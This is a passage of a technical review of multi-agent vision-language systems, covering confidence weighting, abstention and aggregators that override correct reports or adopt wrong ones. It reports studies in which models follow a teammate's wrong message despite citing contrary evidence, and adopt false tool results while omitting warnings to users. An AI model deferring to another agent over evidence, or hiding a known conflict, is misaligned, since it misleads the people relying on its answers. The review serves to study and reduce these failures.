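The reported figures are also inconsistent. For InternVL3-14B on MMBench, the main results give 90.15%, while the ablation study, which removes one component at a time, gives 88.80% for the complete system. Both used three specialists and at most three rounds of debate, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference. GAM-Agent is ahead of DebUnc, the closest rival system at 88.86%, on the first figure but marginally behind it on the second.

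The weights seem to have contributed little. Without debate, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 82.97%, only 0.36 points more than the model alone. One round of debate raised this to 86.21% and three rounds to 86.53%. (The main table has 89.02% for three rounds, another unexplained gap.) In the ablation study, removing debate lowered InternVL3-14B's score by 4.28 points, and removing the step that splits reports into claims and links them to the picture lowered it by 4.72. Raising β from 0.5, which makes the weights nearly equal, to 1.5 added only 0.65 points, and raising it to 3 lost about half of that gain.

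Much of the benefit may come from revision alone. Zhang and colleagues also had copies of the base model revise their answers for three rounds, without uncertainty scores, claim parsing or weights. InternVL3-14B reached 88.50%, achieving three quarters of its gain in the main table, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 86.50%, achieving about 60% of its gain. A builder should therefore test plain revision before adding a weighting scheme.

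### Two failures, recalculated

Zhang and colleagues report the uncertainty scores for both failures but not the weights. We calculated the weights and overall uncertainties below using the default β = 1.5.

| | "Which image is more colorful?" score | Weight | Rhinoceros question, score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object specialist | 0.0991 | 0.36 | 0.1213 | 0.47 |
| Scene specialist | 0.2553 | 0.28 | 0.9481 | 0.14 |
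| Text specialist | 0.0832 | 0.36 | 0.2315 | 0.40 |
| Overall uncertainty | 0.14 | | 0.28 | |

The colour question compares a kitchen in neutral tones with a stingray in deep blue water. The object and scene specialists both favoured the underwater picture, which was also the final answer, and it was wrong. Zhang and colleagues think "colorful" should have meant variety of colour, while the specialists took it to mean intensity. The text specialist reported only that there was no text and recommended leaving text analysis out, but it still received the largest weight, 0.364 against the object specialist's 0.355.

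The other question asks whether two rhinoceroses are the same colour. The object specialist described both as greyish-brown. The text specialist found no text but still agreed with the object specialist about the colour. The scene specialist mentioned soft sunlight, which Zhang and colleagues say may affect how colours appear, but this specialist received the smallest weight. The system wrongly answered that the colours matched.

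Overall uncertainty in both cases is well below the 0.45 needed to start a debate. For the colour question, it is even below the 0.15 at which a debate would end. One uncertain specialist can hardly raise the overall score to 0.45, because its uncertainty also reduces its weight. If two specialists score 0.1 and the third scores the maximum of 1, overall uncertainty is still only 0.20. But the published tables show comments from all three critics, who normally join during a debate, so the conflict score may have triggered one. If so, the debate did not help, because the fact checker approved the specialists' colour judgments in both cases.

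Both cases are shared confident errors rather than harmful overrides. No specialist reported that the kitchen was more colourful or that the rhinoceroses differed, so the aggregator had no correct finding to discard. It may also have adopted the errors, since it received the picture too, according to the published formula. Different weights would not have helped, because every specialist that gave a verdict gave the same wrong one. Giving the scene specialist all the weight on the rhinoceros question would have left the aggregator with a remark about sunlight and no verdict on colour.

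### Confidence, relevance and truth

GAM-Agent weights reports by confidence alone, so irrelevant or wrong reports can receive high weights. "There is no text in this image" is certain and true, but doesn't help decide which picture is more colourful. "The underwater picture is more colourful" is a confident answer to the question, but it is wrong. Because the weights must add up to 1, a confident but irrelevant report also reduces the weight of the reports that address the question.

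The published scores suggest that the confidence measure may count doubts unrelated to the question. The lowest of the 18 scores in the six published cases is 0.0832, which appears five times. It equals 1/(1 + exp(2.4)), the value the hedging-word formula gives a report with no hedging words if k is 8 and the offset is 0.3. The listed setting for k is 1, which would give 0.43. We infer that the scores probably came from counting hedging words, but with a different k from the listed one. The scene report on the rhinoceroses fits this explanation. It contains "possibly", "might" and "may", all about the landscape, the time of day and whether the animals belong to one group. The specialist may therefore have lost influence because of doubts that had nothing to do with colour.

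*Why Keep Your Doubts to Yourself?*, a later paper by several of GAM-Agent's designers, divides uncertainty into perceptual, semantic and inferential kinds. This division could help when a question uses a word like "colorful", because a specialist may see both pictures clearly and still be unsure what the question means.

### How to record that a specialist has nothing to add

One of GAM-Agent's published successes shows another problem with a single score. Its text specialist detected a sign beside a motorcyclist but could not read it. This report scored 0.1651, so by our calculation it received a weight of 0.39, slightly more than the object specialist's correct description of the motorcycle. The formula treated the model's confidence that it could not read the sign as confidence in a finding.

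A builder can avoid this by recording abstention as a status, separate from the uncertainty score. The table lists four possible statuses for the text specialist in the shop example.

| Status | Report | What the aggregator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | "Sign reads 'closed for stocktaking'" | Weigh it if it bears on the question |
| Nothing there | "No writing on the door or window" | Keep it as a fact, with no weight unless the absence matters |
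| Cannot tell | "A sign, too blurred to read" | Give it no weight, and ask for a closer crop |
| Failed | "The text reader returned an error" | Give it no weight, and run it again |

The system should then calculate weights only over the reports that address the question. For the colour question, this would give the object specialist 0.56 and the scene specialist 0.44. The answer would still be wrong, because both chose the underwater picture, but a specialist with nothing to look at would no longer receive any weight.

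The whole system also needs a way to decline to answer. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) mixed answerable questions about pictures and documents with questions they had altered so that the evidence no longer supported an answer. They compared single models with a team in which a reasoner proposes an answer and a verifier can replace it with "I don't know". The table gives their results on the science and engineering questions. The strict instruction presses the model to abstain and states the consequences of wrong answers.

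| Setup | Claude Sonnet 4.5: answerable, correct | Unanswerable, declined | GPT-5: answerable, correct | Unanswerable, declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 60.7% | 1.2% | 68.3% | 4.9% |
| Single model, strict instruction | 59.7% | 41.7% | 61.8% | 37.2% |
| Reasoner and verifier | 38.2% | 82.9% | 53.6% | 61.7% |

The team declined far more of the unanswerable questions but lost many correct answers, probably because the verifier replaced them with refusals. If a correct refusal is worth as much as a correct answer, the team beats the strictly instructed single model only when more than about a third of the questions are unanswerable with Claude, or about a quarter with GPT-5. For most uses, it is better to try the stricter instruction first. Madhusudhan and colleagues also found that models tended to abstain when evidence was missing but tried to reconcile evidence that was degraded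 or contradictory. An aggregator may therefore need an explicit instruction to decline when the specialists' reports conflict.

### Whether specialists' uncertainty predicts a wrong answer

Uncertainty scores could still be useful as a warning, even if they make poor weights. Yu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *CUSP*, tested this with a measure that ignores how hesitantly a report is worded. Each vision-language model answers the same request ten times. Another model groups the answers by meaning, and the share in each group becomes that model's opinion. CUSP averages the opinions with equal weights and measures the entropy of the result, which splits exactly into two parts:

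collective uncertainty = average uncertainty within models + conflict between models

Suppose two models each say several times whether a sign reads "open" or "closed". If each answers "open" five times and "closed" five times, collective uncertainty is 1 bit, all from uncertainty within the models. If one always answers "open" and the other always answers "closed", it is also 1 bit, all from conflict between them. If both always answer "open" but the sign reads "closed", it is zero. Collective uncertainty would also be zero for GAM-Agent's shared errors if the specialists repeated them every time.

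Yu and colleagues first tested ensembles of three models that answered the same question. They evaluated the uncertainty scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Chance is 0.5. Collective uncertainty scored 0.764 for small models and 0.906 for large open ones. For commercial models, conflict alone scored highest, at 0.819.

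Yu and colleagues then built a system closer to a multi-expert pipeline. A text-only aggregator sent three rounds of requests to three small vision-language models and answered 63 of 100 science questions correctly. The specialists' highest collective uncertainty across the rounds predicted the system's errors with an AUROC of only 0.619. With so few questions, we estimate a 95% margin of about ±0.12, so the result is barely distinguishable from chance. Yu and colleagues suggest that later requests clear up what is visible, leaving errors in how the aggregator combines evidence. Measuring uncertainty among the specialists cannot reveal those errors. The early scores are still worth keeping when agents interact over several rounds. In *UMAS* (2026), averaging uncertainty over the whole run predicted errors slightly better than using the last round alone (AUROC 0.745 versus 0.727).

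In CUSP, Yu and colleagues also tested confidence weighting directly, comparing equal weights with weights that favoured models whose ten answers varied least. Ensembles of small models reached 79.29% accuracy with equal weights and 78.01% with confidence weights. The corresponding figures were 93.98% and 94.20% for large models, and 79.70% and 79.68% for commercial ones. Following only the most consistent commercial model gave 71.60%, hardly better than the 71.00% of an average single model. These results agree with GAM-Agent's small gain from raising β, although both comparisons concern particular ways of measuring confidence.

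CUSP's grouping step preserves abstentions by keeping "not visible" separate from any definite answer, but equal weighting then counts each abstention as a vote. If two models answer "not visible" and a third reads the sign correctly, "not visible" wins with two thirds of the weight. Anyone adapting CUSP to specialists with different tasks should remove abstentions before pooling.

### Better sources for the weights

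A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Because calibration is an average over many answers, a calibrated model may still give a misleading score for a particular report. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a model to give separate confidence scores for its perception and its reasoning, and combines them with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low (0.9 and 0.2 give 0.33). This seems well suited to a pipeline in which perception and reasoning can fail separately.

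In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that a model's stated confidence often had little to do with its description of a picture. When they replaced the description with a substantially different one, confidence barely moved in about 40% of comparisons for the untrained 4-billion-parameter model and in 82% to 90% for the VL-Calibration version. Both versions also gave higher confidence when all of the model's reasoning was hidden than when three quarters of it was. These were small models on mathematics questions with pictures, but the result is a reason not to judge a specialist's confidence by its average calibration.

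Token probabilities may work better than stated confidence. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports that these probabilities detected errors with an AUROC of up to 0.99, while the same model's stated confidence did no better than chance. But token probabilities are harder to use for free text. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) points out that "left ventricle" and "the left ventricular region" can be the same correct answer, so the probability of one wording is not the probability of the answer. GAM-Agent's average over a whole report also includes sentences that don't bear on the question.

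How a system combines confidences can matter as much as where they come from. In an example from *Refine and Align* (Pandey, Bardhan and colleagues, 2025), three agents identify a fish as a cardinalfish with confidences of 0.85, 0.70 and 0.95, while a fourth answers "black howler" with 0.90. Averaging the confidences for each answer favors the black howler, by 0.90 to 0.83, while adding them favors the cardinalfish, by 2.50 to 0.90. *MARGIN* (2026) corrects each model's confidence and then adds the results, but its mathematical guarantee does not cover correlated errors, which adding would amplify.

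In Pandey and colleagues' system, specialised visual agents answer questions and a second group debates the answers. Training one specialist for calibration cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy on science questions from 0.232 to 0.058. Debate among specialists trained this way lowered the gap only slightly further, to 0.055, so most of the improvement came before the agents interacted. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026), two models with nearly the same accuracy gained very different amounts from confidence-weighted voting, so accuracy alone can't identify a model whose confidence makes a good weight.

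A builder can instead weight specialists by their measured performance. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) first tests each model on seed questions with known answers. A model's score s in a subject is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, and its weight is exp(s) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all models. GAM-Agent's formula has the same form but uses self-reported confidence instead of measured performance. Confident mistakes lower the score sharply. A model scores −0.9 on a question if it gave the right answer a probability of 0.4, and −4.6 if that probability was 0.01.

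With seven models of mixed quality on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice text questions, these weights gave 87.78% accuracy, compared with 83.81% for equal weights and 85.30% for weights based on accuracy. However, the best single model scored 87.97%. On the easier MMLU set, the weighted panel scored 94.27% and the best single model scored 93.50%.

Zheng and Zhang calculate weights separately for each subject, which partly addresses the problem of relevance. A text specialist tested on different kinds of question could get a high weight for questions about shop signs and almost none for questions about colour. Specialists report partial findings, so a builder would have to write seed questions about those findings as well as final answers.

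A record of each module's past accuracy can also expose a mistake that several modules share, which self-reported confidence cannot. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) looks up how often each agent was right in similar past cases and shares that record with the other agents. In its analysis, agents that share a misconception get a reduced weight, while the others keep a weight of 1. If the weights were summed, three mistaken agents at 0.3 each would total 0.9 and lose to one correct agent. This works only if at least one agent has the correct answer, and none did in either of GAM-Agent's published failures.

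## Why an aggregator drops a correct finding or adopts a wrong one

An aggregator that reads prose may not follow the weights a builder has calculated for the specialists, so the final answer can be bad even when the weights are good. The aggregator can reject a correct report in favor of its own answer (a harmful override) or accept a wrong report against its own evidence (an adopted error). Builders need to know which failure they have, because instructing the aggregator to doubt the reports may reduce adopted errors but increase harmful overrides.

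### Trusting its own view over a correct report

Some of the clearest examples come from models that write and run code while solving mathematics problems. One model had to find the squared distance from the origin to the nearest point of a curve. Its program returned the correct answer, 17, but its own reasoning gave 18, and it answered 18. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) call this failure "Tool Ignored" in *When to Trust Tools?*.

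In a language-model audit of more than 32,000 solutions, between 40% and 60% of the wrong ones contained a contradiction between the solving model's reasoning and the program's output. In over half of these conflicts, the solving model kept its own result. Ignored correct outputs accounted for at least 15% of the errors for every combination of four models and four datasets. This figure is a share of errors, so it doesn't measure how often a model rejects a correct output overall.

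Xu and colleagues reduced the problem without retraining. Their method calculates the geometric mean of the highest token probability at each position in the program. A few low-probability tokens can lower this mean sharply. The system prompts the model to accept the program's output if the mean is above a set threshold, and to use the output to reconsider its reasoning if the mean is below it. Average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points for eight models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. Confidence may be more useful here than it was in GAM-Agent because it is measured on the program that produced the disputed result.

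An aggregator much weaker than its specialists can also drop correct answers. In *AgentCDM*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen-7B-Instruct, five GPT-4 answers to each question and asked it for a final answer. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4 alone scored 69.0%, while the small model scored 58.1% when given GPT-4's answers. It must have replaced many correct answers with wrong ones. The scores don't show whether it relied on its own answers or compared GPT-4's answers badly.

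Similarly, a model can answer from memory even when retrieved text contradicts it. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) asked models questions with passages attached, then changed a fact throughout the passages and asked again. If a model still gave the original fact, it was relying on memory. Depending on the model, this was true of 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could classify. Models were more likely to ignore implausible changes. Qwen2.5-7B kept the remembered date in 4.6% of cases when the false date was 2 to 5 years off, and in 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off.

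Rejecting the altered passages was correct because they were false, but a model that rejects surprising text may also reject a specialist's correct report of something unusual. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, even though the altered passages gave a different value. A citation to a specialist's report therefore doesn't prove that the aggregator used it. A builder can run the same test on an aggregator by changing "closed" to "open" in the text specialist's report and checking whether the answer changes.

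A model is less likely to adopt a statement that contradicts its memory if it has already answered the question. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave models false statements about films, books and similar subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the statement 99.1% of the time when it came with the question, but 85.1% of the time when the model had already answered. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 98.4% and 84.0%. Models also followed false statements less often when the subject was well known. After answering first, Llama 4 Maverick followed the false statement for 84.6% of the most obscure subjects and 53.8% of the best-known ones.

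The instructions mattered even more. All five models followed the statement almost every time when told to answer only from the document, but between 6% and 71% of the time when told to use their own knowledge. GAM-Agent's prompt, which invites the aggregator to add its "own insight", may therefore make it more likely to discard reports, although nobody has tested that prompt in this way.

No fixed rule for choosing between a tool's output and the model's memory will work in every conflict. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) lists outdated information, false information and the model's misuse of the tool among the causes. In all these cases the model's memory may be the better source, but a tool can also supply recent facts that the model never learned.

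### Following a wrong message over sufficient evidence

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* tests the opposite failure in a single handoff. An upstream model answers a question and passes its reasoning and answer to a receiver, which plays the aggregator's role. The receiver also gets enough evidence to answer correctly without this message. The researchers kept the evidence fixed and either replaced the message with a neutral placeholder, showed it as written, or rewrote it to reach a different conclusion.

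The experiments covered 750 questions from five benchmarks. BIRD tests writing database queries and DROP tests reading comprehension, while HotpotQA, LBMusique and L2W require facts from several passages. The five receivers were GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-Plus. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote the messages in the main experiment and was the main receiver, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems.

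A question counted as solvable for a receiver if the receiver answered it correctly from the evidence alone in at least two of three runs. There were 2,667 solvable cases across the 25 combinations of receiver and benchmark. When the receivers saw the message, they answered 297 of these (11.1%) wrongly. The error rate ranged from 1.5% for GPT-4o-mini on L2W to 32% for Kimi K2.6 on BIRD.

These rates understate the effect of a wrong message because they include cases in which the message was right. On BIRD, 92 of the 150 messages were wrong. GPT-4o-mini answered 17 of those 92 questions correctly without the message, but got 11 of the 17 wrong with it.

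The researchers then audited 82 cases in which the message had turned a right answer into a wrong one, all from HotpotQA and LBMusique. In 77 of them (94%), the receiver gave the specific wrong answer in the message. If the extra text had merely confused the receivers, their errors would have been more varied.

Rewriting the messages confirmed that the conclusion mattered. Changing a right conclusion to a wrong one lowered accuracy in all 11 combinations tested, and correcting a wrong conclusion raised it in all 11. On HotpotQA, accuracy fell by 35.9 points in the first case and rose by 22.7 in the second. These rewrites also changed the supporting reasoning, so a further test changed only the answer line and at most one sentence. This smaller edit made 12 of GPT-4o-mini's 48 correct answers wrong on LBMusique, and 9 of 81 on HotpotQA. It had no clear effect on Kimi K2.6, or on any receiver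 for database queries.

### Why an extra message should not hurt

An ideal reasoner can ignore a useless message, so receiving one should never lower its average accuracy. If e is the evidence, m the message and a a possible answer, this can be written as

E_m[max_a P(a is correct | e, m)] ≥ max_a P(a is correct | e)

The right side is the chance of being correct when the reasoner gives the best answer based on the evidence alone. The left side is the average chance of being correct when the reasoner can choose a different answer for each message. The left side cannot be smaller, because the reasoner could still give the evidence-only answer every time.

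The inequality concerns averages, and even an ideal reasoner will sometimes give up a correct answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the evidence points to the right one 80% of the time, and the message is right 90% of the time, independently of the evidence. The reasoner does best by following the message whenever the two conflict. It loses the 8% of cases in which only the evidence was right and gains the 18% in which only the message was right, so its accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. But it also gives up one in ten of the answers it would have got right alone. The 11.1% rate doesn't by itself prove that the receivers judged badly.

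The average results are better evidence, because an ideal reasoner that knew how reliable the messages were could not have lost accuracy on average. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* reports the net effect of the message, with evidence present, for 20 combinations of receiver and benchmark (all but those with DROP). The message significantly lowered accuracy in 13 of them and significantly raised it in four. On BIRD, for instance, GLM-5 lost 23 correct answers and gained 4, a net loss of 12.7 points.

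GPT-4o-mini's messages were right on only 39% of the BIRD questions, while GLM-5 could solve 58% alone. The receivers were not told this, only that the draft "may be wrong". Part of the harm may therefore come from not knowing how accurate the source was. The average effect improved with better sources. On LBMusique, messages from GPT-5.4 raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 29.3 points, even though GPT-4o-mini already had the evidence.

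Wrong messages can also contain useful material. Kimi K2.6 wrote 87 wrong messages for LBMusique, and these lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 22.8 points on the questions it could solve alone but raised it by 19.1 points on the rest. The correct answer appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning for 86% of the questions that benefited, and deleting the whole message would remove it.

### What did not explain or prevent the errors

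The researchers changed the label on the message to test whether the receivers were deferring to a teammate. They used 64 HotpotQA questions that GPT-4o-mini could answer alone but for which the message was wrong. The model gave one wrong answer when the message was hidden, 17 when it was labeled as coming from "a teammate", 16 when it was labeled as coming from "an unverified tool" and 18 when it had no label. Adding an instruction that the evidence takes precedence still left 16 wrong answers.

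Whether the receiver answered before or after seeing the message did not explain the errors either. Receivers that answered first still benefited from correct messages, but answering first did not protect them from wrong ones. Jeripity Venkata found that models resist more after answering, but those models were defending remembered facts, while these receivers had to weigh a message against evidence in the prompt. Resistance in that earlier experiment was also only partial.

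The content of wrong messages made receivers less accurate, beyond any effect of reviewing a question a second time. To test this, the researchers had three receivers review HotpotQA questions twice under the same instructions, once with the message and once with a placeholder. When the message was wrong, the receivers answered 47 questions correctly only with the placeholder and 5 correctly only with the message.

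Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before answering, did not reliably reduce how often models adopted a wrong answer. On HotpotQA, it made little difference for most of the four models tested. GPT-5.4's adoption rate rose from 15% to 32% of eligible cases, though this change was not statistically significant. On LBMusique, Kimi K2.6's rate fell from 91% to 45% on 11 matched questions. GPT-4o-mini adopted the wrong answer on all nine of its eligible questions, with or without step-by-step reasoning.

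Some models had the right facts and still gave the wrong answer. In nearly all of 60 failures, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 cited the relevant evidence in their written reasoning. One question asked which of two film directors, Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter, is from the United States. DeepSeek noted that Wang was born in Hong Kong and Richter in Connecticut, and that the teammate's message "oddly picks Wayne Wang". It then wrote, "I'll follow the teammate's conclusion for consistency."

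Chain-of-thought worked much better against errors the researchers had planted than against specialists' natural mistakes. On HotpotQA, it cut DeepSeek's rate of adopting planted errors from 45% to 9%, and Kimi's from 15% to 1%. Testing a safeguard only with planted errors may therefore overestimate how well it handles natural ones.

### False reports in newer models and other tasks

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, found similar behaviour in 14 models, most of them newer than GPT-4o-mini. They altered web search results, another LLM's summaries and a program's calculations. On items the models had answered correctly without the tool, they then gave the false result 56.4% of the time for web searches, 26.8% for summaries and 33.5% for calculations. For web searches, the rate was still 33.3% to 40.0% in four stronger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet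 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6.

The conflict often appeared in the models' reasoning but not in their answers. When Qwen3-235B in thinking mode adopted a false calculation, its reasoning mentioned a conflict 96.0% of the time and the correct value 64.2% of the time. Across the search and calculation tasks, only 4.2% of the final answers with a false result included a warning to the user. An aggregator's reasoning log may therefore show a problem that is missing from its answer.

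For calculations, six models adopted an average of 40.2% of the false results that came from their own tool calls, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same outputs. For web searches, the two rates were about the same. The conditions also differed in whether the model had access to a tool, so the gap for calculations can't be attributed to labelling alone. Still, a builder should test an aggregator with reports delivered exactly as the finished system will deliver them.

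Yang and colleagues also measured the cost of making models more sceptical. The table gives averages for six models.

| Added instruction | Search: accuracy with correct results | Search: false results adopted | Summaries: accuracy with correct summaries | Summaries: false claims adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 75.4% | 68.1% | 39.0% |
| Compare with your own knowledge | 90.9% | 67.6% | 63.7% | 29.3% |
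| Check conflicts with more tool calls | 94.2% | 70.0% | 69.9% | 35.2% |

Telling models to compare tool results with their own knowledge reduced adopted errors the most, but it also lowered accuracy when the results were correct, which is consistent with more harmful overrides. Telling them to check conflicts with further tool calls helped less but did not lower accuracy on correct results. The equivalent in a multi-expert pipeline would be to let the aggregator query a specialist again or look at the source.

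There is less evidence from systems that work with images. *ToolGate* (2026) examined a visual agent based on Qwen3-VL-30B by asking for its answer immediately before and after each tool call. When the first answer was right and the tool's output was wrong, the second answer was wrong in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). Across all calls, helpful and harmful changes were about equally common, and most calls did not change the answer. The 13.9% rate is lower than most of those for text, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. The result also does not show how models weigh written text against an image.

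### When to remove a suspect message

If an aggregator cannot ignore a wrong message, the system could remove the message first. This requires a detector, and every detector makes mistakes. Let p be its precision, the share of flagged messages that are actually wrong. Let G be the average gain in accuracy from removing a wrong message and L the average loss from removing a right one. Removing a flagged message changes expected accuracy by

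pG − (1 − p)L

This is positive when

p > L / (G + L)

The rule assumes that flagged messages are typical of right and wrong messages in general. A detector that mostly flags obvious errors, which the aggregator would have ignored anyway, helps less than the formula predicts.

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* gives break-even precisions of about 66% for BIRD and 94% for L2W. Its appendix lists the effect of removing every message, not the loss on right messages alone, but the loss follows from the other figures. On BIRD, removing all 150 messages lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, or 2 answers. On the 92 questions with wrong messages, removal raised accuracy by 10.9 points, or 10 answers. It must therefore have cost 12 answers on the 58 questions with right messages, so L is 12/58, or 20.7 points:

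20.7 / (10.9 + 20.7) = 20.7 / 31.6 ≈ 66%

On L2W, removing all 120 messages cost 21.8 points on average, while removing the 16 wrong ones gained 1.7. The loss on the 104 right messages is therefore (120 × 21.8 + 16 × 1.7) / 104, or 25.4 points:

25.4 / (1.7 + 25.4) = 25.4 / 27.1 ≈ 94%

The same calculation for LBMusique gives a loss of 18.9 points and a threshold of about 74%. The researchers also tried a real detector, giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the message and the receiver's evidence. The table compares Gemini's precision with the thresholds and shows the effect of removing the messages it flagged.

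| Benchmark | Messages that were wrong | Precision needed | Detector's precision | Accuracy without removal | Accuracy with removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 61% | 66% | 91.8% | 40.0% | 46.0% |
| LBMusique | 44% | 74% | 81.1% | 53.9% | 55.3% |
| L2W | 13% | 94% | 35.0% | 74.2% | 73.0% |

The rule correctly predicted the direction of all three changes, but the changes were small compared with the statistical uncertainty. Running the same receiver again on the flagged BIRD questions also raised accuracy, to 44.7%, so removing the message may account for only part of the gain. Giving the flagged questions to a different model without the message worked better on all three benchmarks, with accuracy reaching 49.3% on BIRD.

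The thresholds are also rough. A separate run gives about 88% for LBMusique instead of 74%, and in that run removing wrong messages on L2W gained nothing. On HotpotQA, the same run shows that removing wrong messages gained 20.4 points and removing right ones lost 5.2, so the threshold is about 20%. Removing every message is equivalent to using a detector whose precision equals the source's error rate. Half of the HotpotQA messages were wrong, so removing them all would have meant 50% precision, which is above the threshold, and accuracy would have improved.

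A builder therefore has to measure G and L for each specialist and each type of question. To do this, the builder tests the aggregator on questions with known answers, with and without that specialist's report. In the shop example, L is likely to be very large for the text specialist if the aggregator has no photograph, because no other report mentions the sign. Re-grounding should lower L by giving the aggregator another way to read the sign.

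If the detector can identify the error, correcting it may be better than removing the message. In the same experiments, a warning that named the specific conflict between the message and the evidence gave the largest gains, but it relied on the researchers already knowing what was wrong. A general warning that the message might contain errors helped less, and a warning about a made-up error did not help.

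### Training an aggregator with unreliable specialists

Another approach is to train the aggregator to judge reports. *MMedAgent-RL* (Xia, Wang et al., 2025) does this for multiple-choice questions about medical images. A triage model picks a medical specialty, and a stronger general model, such as OpenAI's o3, answers three times in the role of a specialist in that field. A 7-billion-parameter aggregator then gives the final answer. It receives the image and question along with the specialists' answers, so it can check those answers against the source.

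Xia and colleagues trained the aggregator with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The aggregator trained first on questions that all the specialists had answered correctly, then on those that only some had, and finally on those that none had. A correct answer earned 1 point, and using the required format earned 0.5. A bonus for varied outputs started near zero and increased at each stage, to encourage the aggregator to explore answers other than the specialists' when these were unreliable.

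In one published example, the question was whether a tissue sample had small, round, uniform nuclei. A specialist answered that the nuclei varied in size. The trained aggregator rejected this because the nuclei looked uniform in the image, and its answer was correct.

The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 60.9% alone across five benchmarks. Adding the specialists raised this to 63.7%, training the triage model raised it to 65.2%, and training the aggregator raised it to 73.0%. Training the aggregator therefore contributed most of the gain, but the size of its contribution is uncertain because two tables disagree. For the medical questions in MMMU, one table gives 62.6% before the aggregator's training and another gives 50.2% for what appears to be the same setup.

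To test whether the aggregator could do more than pick a specialist's answer, Xia and colleagues selected 400 questions that all three specialists got wrong, so picking alone would score zero. Half came from PathVQA, a pathology question set used in training, and half from OmniMedVQA, which was not.

| Aggregator | PathVQA | OmniMedVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, without the specialists' reports | 4.5% | 2.0% |
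| Untrained, with the reports | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| Trained to imitate correct answers | 10.0% | 7.5% |
| Trained with the three-stage method | 26.5% | 23.0% |

Xia and colleagues argue that the untrained model lacked the knowledge to answer and that the trained one combined valid fragments of the specialists' reasoning. But the untrained model scored 4.5%, far below what guessing would achieve on multiple-choice questions, which suggests that it made the same mistakes as the specialists. Some of the published examples are yes-or-no questions, where an aggregator can be right just by rejecting a unanimous wrong answer. Training may therefore have partly taught the model to reject unanimous answers, which would be harmful when the specialists are right. A builder should count how many unanimous answers the aggregator rejects correctly and how many it rejects wrongly.

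The comparison with a strong single model is also less favourable than the headline result. With GPT-4o as all three specialists, the system averaged 70.9%. GPT-4o alone scored 68.8%, or 70.1% when it answered several times and the most common answer counted. Two simpler trained aggregators, also with 7 billion parameters, scored 64.7% and 65.7% when they merged three GPT-4o answers. Even after training, they lost more correct answers than they gained by fixing wrong ones.

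Yang and colleagues had less success with training on web-search questions. They tried several common methods, including reinforcement learning on a mixture of correct and false results, on three models. Training a model to prefer answers that resist false results reduced adopted errors by at most 4.7 points, from 83.1% to 78.4%, and lowered accuracy on correct results by 1.7 points. The medical aggregator may have learned more partly because it had an image to check the reports against, which Yang's models lacked, but the two experiments differ in many other ways.

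### Comparing competing answers

Zhao and colleagues trained an aggregator to follow the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a procedure from intelligence analysis. The aggregator lists the possible answers, collects the evidence, and marks each piece as consistent with, inconsistent with, or irrelevant to each answer. After checking these marks for bias, it provisionally picks the answer with the least evidence against it, then looks for objections to that choice. The table applies the central step to the shop example.

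| Evidence | The shop is open | The shop is closed for stocktaking |
|---|---|---|
| The lights are on | Consistent | Consistent |
| The door is open | Consistent | Consistent |
| The street is busy | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| The sign reads "closed for stocktaking" | Inconsistent | Consistent |

The sign is the only evidence against either answer, and an aggregator that looks only for support for its first impression can miss it. The procedure still depends on accurate marks. An aggregator that marked the lights as inconsistent with stocktaking could follow every step and still reach the wrong answer.

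Used as a prompt, without any training, the procedure gave mixed results. Zhao and colleagues tested it on three sets of multiple-choice text questions, with each model generating five answers and then aggregating them itself. Accuracy averaged 67.9% across five models, compared with 66.0% when the models were simply asked to decide. But GPT-4, the strongest of the five, fell from 71.2% to 64.2% on MMLU-Pro, so a more elaborate procedure may not help a capable aggregator.

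A 7-billion-parameter model was trained in two stages. The first rewarded correct answers, the right format and following the procedure exactly. In the second, the model increasingly saw a simplified version of the instructions, and the reward required only that its reasoning resemble the procedure in meaning. The first stage alone left the model at 49.4% on MMLU-Pro, below the 52.5% for a plain prompt, so rewarding an aggregator for filling in the right headings apparently doesn't teach it to weigh evidence. Both stages together gave 65.2%.

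After both training stages, the aggregator scored 71.0% on MMLU-Pro when it merged GPT-4's answers, 2 points above GPT-4 alone, so a small aggregator need not lower a stronger specialist's accuracy. The untrained Qwen-7B-Instruct scored 58.1% with the same procedure. With answers from the much weaker Mistral-7B, which scored 32.5% alone, the trained aggregator reached 61.8%. Some of that gain probably came from the aggregator answering the questions itself instead of judging Mistral's answers better. Zhao and colleagues don't report the trained aggregator's score when working alone, which is needed to separate the two effects.

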